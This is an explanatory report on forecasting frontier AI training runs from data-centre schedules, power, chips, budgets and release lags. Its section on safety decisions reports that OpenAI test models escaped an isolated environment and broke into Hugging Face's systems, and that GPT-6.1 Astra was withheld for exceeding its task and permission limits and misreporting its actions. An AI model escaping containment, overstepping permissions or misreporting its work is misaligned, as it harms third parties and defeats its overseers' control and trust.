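The bands for the largest sites are narrower because there is more public information about them and Epoch has studied them more closely. Epoch warns that future dates are more uncertain than past ones, and that a delay is more likely than an early opening. Forecasters should therefore assume at least as much uncertainty as the bands show. The bands apply to the date when the whole block works, so a forecaster using them should skip the separate draws for power, building, chips and network.

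Shared shocks need more thought because they break the assumption that delays average out. Several recent examples affected many sites at once:

- In Texas, the governor paused data-centre connections to audit all the requests. The Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi-Weekly Update* (2026) says this effectively paused 20% of the country's pipeline.
- Nscale blames the problem at Loughton on a shortage of grid capacity across London, which would affect other sites there too.
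- Core Scientific, which was building a campus in Denton, Texas, cited problems with the redesign of Nvidia's GB200 among the reasons for its delay. Knuhtsen and colleagues say these problems were well known among companies of its kind.

Each shock should affect only the blocks exposed to it. A pause on new connections in Texas does not delay a building that already has power, or one in Ohio. A transformer shortage delays only sites still waiting for a transformer.

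Sites can also fail together after they open. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2026 that disconnected more than 3 GW of data-centre load at once. Events like this belong in the estimate of time lost during a run, since they don't change the ready date.

### A small example

The earlier worked example has two blocks of 500,000 H100e, due on day 0 and day 90. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 35% utilisation finishes on day 129 if everything goes to plan. Suppose a forecaster makes this estimate well before day 0 and adds the following:

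- Each ready date has an independent, normally distributed error, with an 80% chance of being within three months.
- The capacity of the site has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate. Both blocks get the same error, because they have the same design and chips.
- There is a 10% chance that the developer cancels the second block.
- There is a 20% chance of a shock that delays both blocks by 180 days.

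The first two use Epoch's bands for the largest sites. The last two are assumptions for illustration. The run starts as soon as either block is ready. With enough draws, the finish dates settle near these values:

| What the simulation includes | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of finishing by day 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in dates and capacity | Day 50 | Day 124 | Day 196 | 53% |
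| The same, with possible cancellation | Day 51 | Day 127 | Day 205 | 51% |
| The same, with a shared shock | Day 59 | Day 146 | Day 310 | 41% |
| The same, but with separate shocks for each block | Day 62 | Day 150 | Day 263 | 39% |

In the first row, the median is slightly earlier than the best guess because a run doesn't have to wait for every block. If one block is very late, the other can finish the run alone. The bias toward early dates comes from the blocks' own ready dates, since each block has to wait for its last item, and adding up the blocks doesn't make it worse.

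Cancellation has little effect here, because it's unlikely and the first block could finish the run by about day 167 without the second. Cancellation would matter much more for a run that needs the whole site.

The last two rows show why it matters whether delays are shared. In both rows, each block has the same chance of the same delay. The 90th percentile is day 263 if the shocks are separate, because one block can usually carry on while the other waits, and day 310 if one shock hits both. The medians are only four days apart, so a forecaster who looked only at them would miss the 47-day gap at the 90th percentile.

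This example still assumes the original dates were unbiased. Epoch's November 2025 forecasts were too early by nearly three months on average. The shocks in the example already add 36 days on average (20% of 180), and past errors include shocks of this kind, so adding the full three months would count some delays twice. If the November errors are typical, both ready dates should be about 50 days later still. That would put the median at around day 196, more than two months after the best-guess date.

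## Forecasting past the sites already under construction

Builders haven't yet started on most of the data centres that will open in 2030, so satellite images can't show them. This makes Epoch AI's site schedule of little use beyond the next two or three years. The records extend to 2030, but Epoch AI thinks they are likely to cover the largest sites only from 2024 to 2028. After that, capacity appears to stop growing because later sites are missing, and a forecaster could mistake this for a slowdown.

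To look further ahead, forecasters can extrapolate from past growth, model how long larger projects take, or estimate how much compute the supply of power, chips and money would allow.

### Extending the trend

Epoch AI tracked which data centre had the most computing capacity at each date since August 2024, when Colossus 1 launched, and fitted an exponential curve to ten observations. The highest capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

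Ten observations are too few to estimate the growth rate precisely. In Epoch's 1,000 simulations with random errors, 90% of the growth rates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Epoch calls this range illustrative rather than a true confidence interval. The fitted line puts the largest site at about 490,000 H100e at the start of 2026. Four more years of growth would give 14 million at the low rate, 58 million at the central rate and 330 million at the high rate, so the trend alone gives only a very rough forecast for 2030.

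For 2027 and 2028, we can compare the line with the schedule of known sites as it stood in mid-2026:

| Date | Fitted line, million H100e | Site schedule, million H100e | Largest site in the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Colossus 2 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2.9 | 1.1 | Colossus 2 |
| 1 October 2027 | 3.9 | 2.0 | Goodnight (Google) |
| 15 November 2027 | 4.5 | 3.5 | QTS Cedar Rapids |
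| 1 January 2028 | 5.2 | 3.7 | Hyperion (Meta) |

In July 2027, scheduled capacity is well below the line's 90% prediction interval of about 2.1 to 4.0 million. Epoch expects capacity to return to the trend around the start of 2028. By then, scheduled capacity is just inside the interval but still 29% below the line, about three and a half months behind it.

This schedule predates Epoch's higher power estimate for Colossus 2. If the extra power serves the same mix of chips, the site has about 1.46 million H100e, almost exactly what the line gives for early December 2026, and the gap has closed for now. It will reopen in 2027 unless another site opens early, and by July the largest site would have half the capacity the line gives.

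The schedule is uncertain. Epoch's 2025 forecast for Fairwater Wisconsin, 5 million H100e in September 2027, was above the line, but by mid-2026 the largest forecast for any site on 1 October 2027 was 2 million. The schedule also adds capacity in large steps. Hyperion, for example, goes from zero in December 2026 to 3.7 million H100e thirteen months later. Real campuses usually open building by building, so the record will probably rise earlier and more smoothly than the table suggests.

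The next table shows how the gap affects finish dates. It assumes that one run uses the whole site at 35% utilisation and that the site doesn't grow during the run. The smaller target, 10²⁸ FLOP, is roughly what fivefold yearly growth implies for mid-2027.

| Capacity used | Start | Finish, 10²⁸ FLOP | Finish, 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line, 2.9 million H100e | 1 July 2027 | 28 August 2027 | 14 April 2028 |
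| Colossus 2, 1.1 million | 1 July 2027 | 30 November 2027 | 30 July 2029 |
| Colossus 2, 1.46 million | 1 July 2027 | 24 October 2027 | 23 January 2029 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, 3.5 million | 15 November 2027 | 2 January 2028 | 11 July 2028 |
| Hyperion, 3.7 million | 1 January 2028 | 15 February 2028 | 14 August 2028 |

Using the line instead of the schedule would make the forecast for the smaller run about two months too early, even with the higher estimate for Colossus 2. The forecast for the larger run would be three months too early if a developer gets all of the Cedar Rapids site, and four months too early if the run has to wait for Hyperion. Epoch names no user for the Cedar Rapids site.

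Site capacity has also grown only 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier runs has grown fivefold. If both trends continue, runs will have to become about 1.5 times as long each year, reach higher utilisation or use several sites.

### Modelling longer lead times

A trend fitted to the past assumes that the next tenfold increase will be as quick as the last. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued against this in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), written for Epoch AI. They define lead time as the period from planning a new AI model to deploying it, and estimate how it grows with the size of the investment:

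| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new, cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

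This is roughly one extra year for every tenfold increase in compute. Longer lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. Edelman and Ho expect them to pay for a smaller increase, see how much money the resulting models make, and then decide about the next one. Investors wait longer for that evidence when each step takes longer.

Their example is OpenAI, which they estimate had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times push the date to around 2035.

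The delays accumulate, which is how they reach five years even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. Suppose OpenAI grows 2.2-fold in each step and the first step takes a year. With one extra year per tenfold increase, each step takes about four months longer than the one before. OpenAI needs a little over five steps, which take about 9.3 years in total, compared with 5.3 if each step took a year.

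Edelman and Ho aren't certain of the one-year figure. Near the end of the article, they write that lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, although their main estimate is a year. The same step-by-step calculation, starting in mid-2025, shows how much this matters:

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 |
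| 4 months | Early 2032 |
| 8 months | Mid-2033 |
| 1 year | Late 2034 |

They give other reasons to doubt that a slowdown will happen. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before its release. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, or pay more to build faster, as xAI did with Colossus 1. Robots might eventually speed up construction. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, because they don't think these measures can shorten lead times enough.

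The model also describes a company's whole stock of compute. Edelman and Ho thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, because developers could give those runs a larger share of that stock.

Construction since then has mostly been faster than the model's estimates. Amazon's Indiana campus passed a gigawatt about 18 months after building began, compared with two to three years in the table. Stargate Abilene is taking a little over two years, which is within that range. Edelman and Ho expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but under the mid-2026 schedule it would have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. The 2028 date is still a projection, and Epoch's entry for April 2026 shows no working capacity at Hyperion.

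Spending hasn't slowed either. According to Epoch AI, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its 2026 compute spending at $50 billion in testimony, three times as much as in 2025. That growth is faster than the 2.2-fold annual rate that Edelman and Ho expected to decline. OpenAI also forecasts that its data-centre capacity will rise from 1.9 GW in 2025 to "low double-digit" GW in 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than the threefold annual growth from 2023 to 2025.

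The best evidence for the model is the pause in the site schedule. Apart from the later expansion of Colossus 2, no site sets a new record between July 2026 and October 2027, whereas the longest earlier gap was under six months. We would expect this pause if the largest sites now take longer to build, but one gap in a projected schedule is weak evidence. The model is probably right about the direction, but a full extra year per tenfold increase now looks too pessimistic for data centres. It may still be right for chip factories, for which the site schedule provides no evidence.

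### What power, chips and data would allow

Instead of predicting what companies will build, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), by Epoch AI, asked how large a training run could be by 2030 if a developer were willing to pay for it. The study looked at four limits:

| Limit | Estimated supply for one run | Largest possible run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
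| Power across a US network of sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Minimum time per training step | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the total used to train Grok 4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to become the limiting factor first, then chips.

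The power estimate started from Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other overheads, the chips needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's did, or roughly 6 GW.

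To see whether one company could get that much, Epoch projected 30 GW of AI data centres in the United States by 2030. It guessed that the largest company would have a third of this and could give 80% of its share, or about 8 GW, to one run.

Some of these assumptions now look wrong. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, finds that run lengths may level off, and cites reports that frontier training has stabilised at around two months. Without the threefold increase in length, the 2024 calculation puts the power needed at 17 GW instead of 6 GW. But power has arrived faster than Epoch expected. The 99 sites in its latest database already have 15.7 GW of IT power, more than half of what Epoch projected for the United States in 2030, although some of those sites are in other countries.

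*AI in 2030* forecasts that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year. By 2030, the largest runs would use about 10²⁹ FLOP and need about 10 GW of power. The report finds no technical obstacle that would clearly prevent this growth, provided developers spread training over several sites. The cluster for such a run would cost about $200 billion, so Epoch AI considers investment the main uncertainty. The report describes the next generation of clusters, up to 2028, as already "priced in".

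The 10²⁹ figure may even be low. Four- to fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would reach it between late 2028 and mid-2029.

The supply estimates also provide a check on the trend in site capacity. A site with 58 million H100e in 2030 would need about 66 GW with the chips in Abilene's first building. It would need 25 GW if efficiency improves 1.28-fold a year, the rate in the 2024 study, and about 6 GW at the faster rate of Google's buildings in Omaha. According to the 2024 study, a single location was unlikely to get more than 10 GW, so capacity on one campus can keep doubling every seven months until 2030 only if chip efficiency improves much faster than 1.28-fold a year.

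Worldwide chip production sets another limit. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth showed no sign of slowing in late 2026, when Broadcom's quarterly shipments of Google's chips doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. But frontier runs have been growing faster than chip sales, so they take an increasing share of the world's compute.

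According to *AI in 2030*, a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025. If no developer can devote more than 26% of capacity to one run (a third times 80%, as in the 2024 study), that share can grow about tenfold. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and chip supply growing 2.5-fold, the share would reach 26% between 2028 and 2030. After that, runs could grow only as fast as chip supply, unless they became longer or more efficient.

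### When budgets stop growing

Developers could run out of money before they run out of power or chips. Training compute has grown quickly partly because developers spend more each year, and no company can keep multiplying its spending indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, the cost of the hardware in the largest clusters has grown 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest cluster cost $200 billion in 2030, the largest in 2035 would cost about $5 trillion.

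Once budgets level off, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.35-fold a year, so a fivefold increase in training compute, which recently took one year, would take more than five years. A thousandfold increase would take 23 years instead of a little over four.

*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online essay, predicts that this slowdown will leave training systems at 2 GW in 2028, whereas the trend from 2022 to 2026 implied 5 GW. It expects 5 GW systems between 2029 and 2031, when each leading company has about 10 GW and uses half of it for training. A company with 10 GW would spend at least $100 billion a year on compute, and pretraining would then grow little faster than hardware improves.

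The essay's logic is sound, but its dates depend on how much revenue AI brings in. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 would take it to about 10 GW at least two years before the essay expects, and the $50 billion it plans to spend in 2026 is half the yearly spending at which the essay expects growth to flatten. Either the slowdown will come sooner, or investors will pay for more than the essay assumes. A forecaster should treat the year in which budgets level off as uncertain and update it when companies report their revenue and spending plans.

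### How slower compute growth delays capabilities

Many people want to forecast compute because they expect more of it to produce more capable models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress on long tasks. It uses the "time horizon" developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

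Their model has three steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute.
3. If total compute grows more slowly, both training and algorithmic progress therefore slow down in proportion.

The result is a simple rule:

**future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)**

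These are exponential growth rates, so halving the rate of compute growth lengthens the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. For example, if growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would slip by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 by four.

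To test the model, the researchers compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models within each family use the same algorithms. The horizon rose with compute at a fairly steady rate over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off slightly at the highest compute levels. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive, since it covers only two families. If the levelling-off is real, delays would be much longer. For example, models would reach a one-week horizon seven years late instead of two.

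The most disputable assumption is that compute, not researchers' time, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, because halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. But the model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. If AI can do that, slower construction would matter much less. The data end in 2025, so the estimated delays are more useful than the calendar dates.

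### Joining a long-range forecast to the site schedule

The right method depends on how far ahead the finish date is:

- **Up to the end of 2027**, use the site schedule. A site large enough to set a record by then should already be under construction, so the trend is only a check for missing sites.
- **In 2028 and 2029**, use the schedule as a lower estimate and the trend as an upper one. Epoch reviewed every known site that could set a record and concluded that growth is unlikely to exceed the trend through 2028.
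- **From 2030**, start with slower growth from the lead-time model, and check the result against the limits on power, chips and money.

The 3.3-fold rate applies only to forecasts for a single site. For a developer's whole fleet, company-wide growth is more relevant. Epoch AI suggests that the leading developers' H100e could grow about fourfold in another year.

To join the two parts, the forecaster takes these steps:

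1. Find the last date on which the schedule is still likely to include the largest sites. Here that is January 2028.
2. Allow for the usual slippage, which averaged nearly three months in Epoch's earlier forecasts.
3. Start the extrapolation from the scheduled capacity on that date, not from the fitted line. Starting from 5.2 million H100e instead of 3.7 million would make every later date about three and a half months too early.
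4. In each simulated future, draw one growth rate and a year in which growth slows. Drawing a new rate every year would let fast and slow years cancel out, which would make the forecast look too certain.
5. Stop the growth if it exceeds what power or chip supply allows.

Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in under six months. At 35% utilisation, the developer would need a site with about 10 million H100e, which would finish the run in 167 days. The table leaves out slippage and starts from January 2028.

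| Starting capacity and growth | Site reaches 10 million H100e | Run finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 million (fitted line), 3.3-fold a year | July 2028 | January 2029 |
| 3.7 million (schedule), 5.1-fold | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| 3.7 million, 3.3-fold | October 2028 | April 2029 |
| 3.7 million, 2.3-fold | March 2029 | August 2029 |
| 3.7 million, 1.35-fold (budgets level off) | April 2031 | October 2031 |

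In the last row's scenario, a developer wouldn't wait until 2031, because it could link several sites or accept a longer run. The same run, started at Hyperion in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100e, would take 15 months and finish in late March 2029, slightly before a run that waited for the larger site at the 3.3-fold growth rate.

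## From a finished training run to a released model

After the main run ends, the developer has to train the model further, test it, prepare enough chips to serve it, and decide whether to release it. These steps can take a few weeks or several months, and some finished models never come out.

### The steps before release

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply RL. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quotes Musk as saying in November 2026 that pretraining of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.8 was done, that the fine-tuning data had needed "a lot of cleanup", and that the model was now in RL. Engineers had also rewritten the software for RL and for serving the model, which took extra time. Musk planned to give some users access that week, so the steps can overlap. A forecaster who has already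 included RL in the compute target should count only the other steps towards the lag.

Safety testing can send a model back for more training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI used public and private benchmarks, and asked experts to direct the model at a browser and an operating system with strong defences. Astra got a perfect score on one public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

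Serving the model can cause a further delay. Vladimir Nesov, who forecasts AI models from the hardware that companies are building, argues that a large model is slow and expensive to run unless its parameters fit in the memory of one server or a few. Nvidia's older eight-chip servers have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, while a GB200 server with 72 chips has about 14 terabytes. A developer could therefore train a large model on its first GB200 servers, then have to restrict access until it has enough of them for all its customers. But DeepSeek serves its V3 model from groups of 320 chips in 40 servers, so a model doesn't have to fit in one. Limited memory probably leads to high prices and usage limits more often than it delays a launch.

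Developers rarely publish the date on which a run ended, so there are few measured lags:

- **GPT-5.5:** about 30 days. AgentWiki's *GPT-5.5 'Spud'* gives 24 March 2026 as the end of pretraining, and OpenAI released the model on 23 April. The wiki relies on a newsletter, so the first date is weak. But Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that some Nvidia employees had already tested the model for several weeks, so a usable version existed well before the launch.
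- **GPT-6 Astra:** at least 27 days. OpenAI had results from internal safety tests by 7 August 2026 and released the model on 3 September, after deliberately slowing down.
- **GPT-4:** at least ten weeks. OpenAI trained it in 2022 and released it in March 2023.

One to three months is a reasonable allowance between the end of training and release when nothing has gone wrong. The example run that finishes on day 129 would then lead to a release between about day 159 and day 219.

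### Which cluster trained which model

The table matches models to the clusters that trained them. A link is "confirmed" if the developer has named the site, and "inferred" if outsiders worked it out.

| Cluster and model | Cluster ready | Training | Release | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Grok 3 | August 2024 | About 90 days | February 2025 | Confirmed |
| Goodyear, GPT-4.5 | 2024, exact date unknown | 2024 | February 2025 | Inferred |
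| Stargate Abilene, GPT-5.5 | First building September 2025, second December 2025 | Pretraining reportedly ended 24 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | Confirmed |
| Stargate Abilene, GPT-6 Astra | The same | Dates undisclosed | 3 September 2026 | "Stargate site in Texas" confirmed, Abilene inferred |
| Colossus 2, Grok 5 | In stages during 2026 | Undisclosed | Not released by 10 November 2026 | Inferred |

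**Grok 3** is the simplest case. It was the first model xAI trained on Colossus 1, according to vc.ru's *Илон Маск заявил, что xAI обучает модель на 10 трлн параметров*. Stratechery was already analysing it on 18 February 2025, about six months after the cluster launched. The training run took three of those months. xAI spent the other three on work before and after the run, but the public dates don't show how much time went to each.

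**GPT-4.5** is less useful for measuring lags. Outside observers think OpenAI trained it on about 100,000 H100s at a Microsoft campus in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI lists it as trained across several clusters, so Goodyear may have been only one of them. Without a ready date for each cluster, we can't calculate how long the model took.

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* confirms that the company trained **GPT-5.5** at Abilene on GB200 servers. OpenAI released the model about seven months after Abilene's first building opened and four months after the second. It doesn't specify which part of the training took place there. AgentWiki puts the pretraining at Abilene, while Nesov thinks OpenAI used the site for RL.

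It is easy to match a cluster to the wrong model. In March 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI was training a model at Abilene that he hoped would be "the best model in the world". *GPT-6*, an online log of news about OpenAI's models, took this to mean GPT-6. After GPT-5.5 came out, Nesov concluded that Altman had probably meant GPT-5.5. The time from the remark to the release is about six weeks if he meant GPT-5.5 and almost six months if he meant GPT-6.

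GPT-6 Astra allows a rough check of the forecasting method. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at the Texas site. Abilene's first two buildings hold about 100,000 chips, or 255,000 H100e, and both were working by 24 December 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a model released in early September 2026 would need about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Starting on 24 December at 35% utilisation, the two buildings would finish that run in 210 days, on 22 July. Adding a month for the remaining steps puts the release in late August, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

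The agreement is partly luck. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's compute, its start date or its utilisation, and the release would have come earlier without the safety delays. A forecaster also wouldn't have known how many chips the run used. Including the third and fourth buildings from late May would have moved the calculated finish a month earlier, to 22 June.

The full campus may matter more for the next model. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, Nvidia's chief executive has mentioned plans to bring 400,000 chips online, about as many as Abilene's eight buildings will hold.

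**Grok 5** has not been released yet. In November 2025, Musk said it would have 6 trillion parameters and come out in 2026. He later listed seven models in training at Colossus 2, with up to 10 trillion parameters. The list, as reported by vc.ru, includes neither Grok 5 nor any model with 6 trillion parameters, so the plan may have changed. The seven models also share the site's chips, so dividing Grok 5's compute by the speed of the whole campus would underestimate how long its training takes.

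IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports that on 10 November 2026 Musk expected Grok 5 to surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months", or by January or February 2027. Tesla Mag's *Un stand de tir et un entrepôt de Spam* relays Musk's claim that two buildings with 220,000 chips each are set up for training, and that a third building of the same size would open at the same site in late November. Musk is the only source for these figures.

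### How Nesov's predictions turned out

Nesov's forecasts are a useful test because he uses the dates of clusters to work out which models they make possible. He usually states his forecasts as possibilities rather than firm predictions.

| When he made it | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Abilene has 100,000 chips by summer 2025, and a new model finishes training around the end of the year | About 100,000 chips were working in late December. The first model with a confirmed link to the site came out in April 2026 |
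| 2025 | Abilene has 400,000 to 500,000 chips in 2026, enough for a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Epoch projected about 400,000 for 1 November 2026 |
| Second half of 2025 | The whole campus comes online between February and June 2026 | Four of eight buildings were working by late May, and Epoch projected the last two for 1 November |
| Second half of 2025 | OpenAI's first model that combines the size of GPT-4.5 with RL on the scale of pretraining arrives well into 2026, after the rest of Abilene opens | GPT-5.5 came out in April, before the third building opened, but its size and RL compute are undisclosed |
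| Second half of 2025 | Gemini 3 comes out in early 2026 | Google released it in November 2025 |
| Late 2025 | xAI can offer Grok 5 to its users from early 2026 | Grok 5 was still unreleased on 10 November 2026 |

The first row comes from a reader's summary of Nesov's view. He replied with corrections to other points but left this one alone.

Nesov's forecasts got the amount of capacity about right but were several months too early. For the third row, he started from a remark by Crusoe's chief executive in July 2025 that the last six buildings would come online in "just over 200 days". He expected the campus to be ready by the end of February 2026 if this meant working computers, or three to four months later if it meant buildings where computers still had to be installed. He was right to distinguish the two, but even the later date was four months too early. Epoch's own forecasts for large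 sites also tended to be too early.

Gemini 3 came out a little before he expected, while Grok 5 is at least several months behind the date he predicted, even though Colossus 2 is now the largest site in Epoch's database. Knowing when a cluster opens therefore helps more with predicting what a developer could train than what it will release, or when.

Nesov also expected OpenAI to keep a relatively small model as its flagship until it had enough GB200 servers, in mid to late 2026. GPT-5.5 might be evidence against this, or it might be the larger model, released slightly early. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so nobody outside the company can tell which.

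### When safety decisions set the date

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its response delayed several training runs that already had chips:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the incident | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
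| 7 August | Slowed Astra's development because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned RL runs were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

The two-week pause and the extra testing delayed GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company hadn't announced a release date, so the length of the delay is unknown. The RL run that resumed on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so it didn't determine when GPT-6 Astra came out.

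OpenAI hasn't said exactly when it put the large RL run on hold, but if it did so by the end of July, the hold lasted at least four weeks. Some of the chips stayed in use because smaller training jobs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In the accumulation formula, the run's share of the chips is zero during a hold, so a four-week hold delays the finish date by four weeks. OpenAI acknowledges that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

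GPT-6.1 Astra got much closer to release. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* quotes Saachi Jain, who is responsible for safety systems at OpenAI, as saying that the model had improved in some respects but didn't reliably stay within the limits of its task and permissions. It also fell short in reporting its actions to users.

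OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after confirming that decision. Users therefore got an improved Astra two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October the launch would have been. No public evidence shows whether GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of GPT-6.1, or whether the RL run that resumed in August contributed to either model.

Anthropic similarly withheld its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was too good at finding flaws in software. Veja reports that in June the company released a version derived from Mythos, with tighter restrictions.

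A simulation of release dates should therefore include some chance of a hold lasting weeks, and some chance that the developer abandons the model and releases its successor instead. Of the three Astra versions, OpenAI delayed one and withheld another. Three versions from one company in an unusual year are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the probability isn't negligible.

A developer may be able to use a model internally while withholding it from customers. The date a model finishes training is therefore a better guide to what AI companies can do than the date customers get it.

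### How a smaller run can produce a better model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was more capable, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI reused the GPT-4o base and improved it through RL and other post-training, OpenAI didn't have to wait for a bigger pretraining run to make this advance.

RL could improve the model with so little extra compute because OpenAI had started from a low level of RL. Suppose that RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Increasing it 20-fold, as Cursor did with one of its models, raises total compute by only 19%. But a second 20-fold increase would bring RL to four times the compute of pretraining and multiply the total by more than four. Scaling up RL therefore takes little extra compute at first, but eventually needs large amounts of capacity, like any other way of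 improving a model. OpenAI's return to a record-sized run for Astra fits this explanation.

Better training methods also reduce the compute that a given capability requires, by Epoch AI's estimate about threefold a year. Suppose that a capability takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and that a developer has only Abilene's first two buildings, running at 35% utilisation:

| Methods used | Compute needed, FLOP | Length of run, days |
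|---|---|---|
| Today's | 5 × 10²⁷ | 328 |
| Those available in six months | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 189 |
| Those available in a year | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 109 |

If a campus four times as large opened in a year, the developer could complete the last run there in 27 days, 82 days sooner than if it started the same run on the old buildings that day. Starting on the old buildings today would deliver the capability even earlier, since that run would finish before the new campus opened.

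Nesov disputes that progress in methods is this fast. He argues that many improvements help only the models of their time, so multiplying each year's gains together overstates the total. He cites a direct comparison in which six years of changes to the standard model architecture produced about a fivefold saving, or 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, waiting a year would shorten the run only from 328 days to 251. Nesov acknowledges that the comparison left out mixtures of experts, and it also didn't cover gains from RL, so 1.3-fold is probably too low. The comparison is still a reason not to assume a threefold gain every year.

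OpenAI's latest models are an example of the falling cost of using AI models. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two models released on 17 November, scored 57 on a broad index of AI benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, released 75 days earlier, had reached about the same score but cost $6.24 per task, compared with $1.01 for Sol. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Sol, so the comparison doesn't prove that training was cheaper too.

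Having the largest cluster doesn't guarantee the best model. When IBTimes UK reported on Grok 4.8, SpaceXAI had the largest site in Epoch's database, but Musk conceded that the model was "not as good" as Opus 5.5.

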